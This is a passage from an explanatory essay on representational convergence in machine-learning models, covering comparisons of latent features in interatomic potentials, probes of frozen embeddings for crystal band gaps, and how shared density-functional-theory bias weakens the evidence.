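Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, add that similarity alone can't establish what the models represent. If poor light makes a horse trigger the same internal state as a dog, we can't tell from the correlation whether the state means "dog" or "dog, or horse in poor light". They recommend looking at what the rest of the system uses the state for, which is close to Ramsey's approach. Like the convergent abstraction hypothesis, *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) attributes convergence to shared pressures rather than to a single true picture.

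Other researchers have found large differences between models of matter. Chorna, Tisi and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, tried to reconstruct the internal features of four such models from one another. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is roughly total failure, the average error was 0.66 with a single linear mapping and 0.37 with separate mappings for different regions. They don't find this surprising, because training only requires a model to produce correct outputs, so one feature could encode the energy while the rest encode unrelated details.

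Two models can still share the information that matters for a new use. Stepurko and Laulainen (2026), in *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable*, took two models that researchers had trained on energies, forces and stresses, and left them unchanged. They then trained separate predictors to read other properties of crystals from the models' internal activity. The table gives the share of variance these predictors explained, compared with predictors that knew only which elements a crystal contained:

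| Property | Elements only | ORB-v3 | UMA-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band gap (the energy an electron needs to conduct) | 70% | 89% | 91% |
| Resistance to compression | 88% | 95% | 96% |
| Density of magnetism | 82% | 85% | 84% |

For band gaps, much of the improvement disappeared when the models had random connections instead of trained ones, so the models had learned something useful for a task nobody trained them on. A linear predictor built for one model worked nearly as well on the other after a linear conversion, even though the two models differed in which atoms they represented as similar.

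The applications are less independent than they seem, which weakens the apparent consilience. The energies used in training and the band gaps used to test the predictors both came from density functional theory, an approximate quantum-mechanical method. The common version of this method underestimates real band gaps by about 30–50%, and Stepurko and Laulainen note that their predictors reproduce that bias. For a crystal with a true gap of 2 electronvolts, the method would compute a gap of between 1 and 1.4, and the predictor would score best by giving the computed figure. Success here is evidence that the models have learned how the method behaves, and only indirect evidence that they are right about crystals. Laboratory measurements would provide a more independent test.
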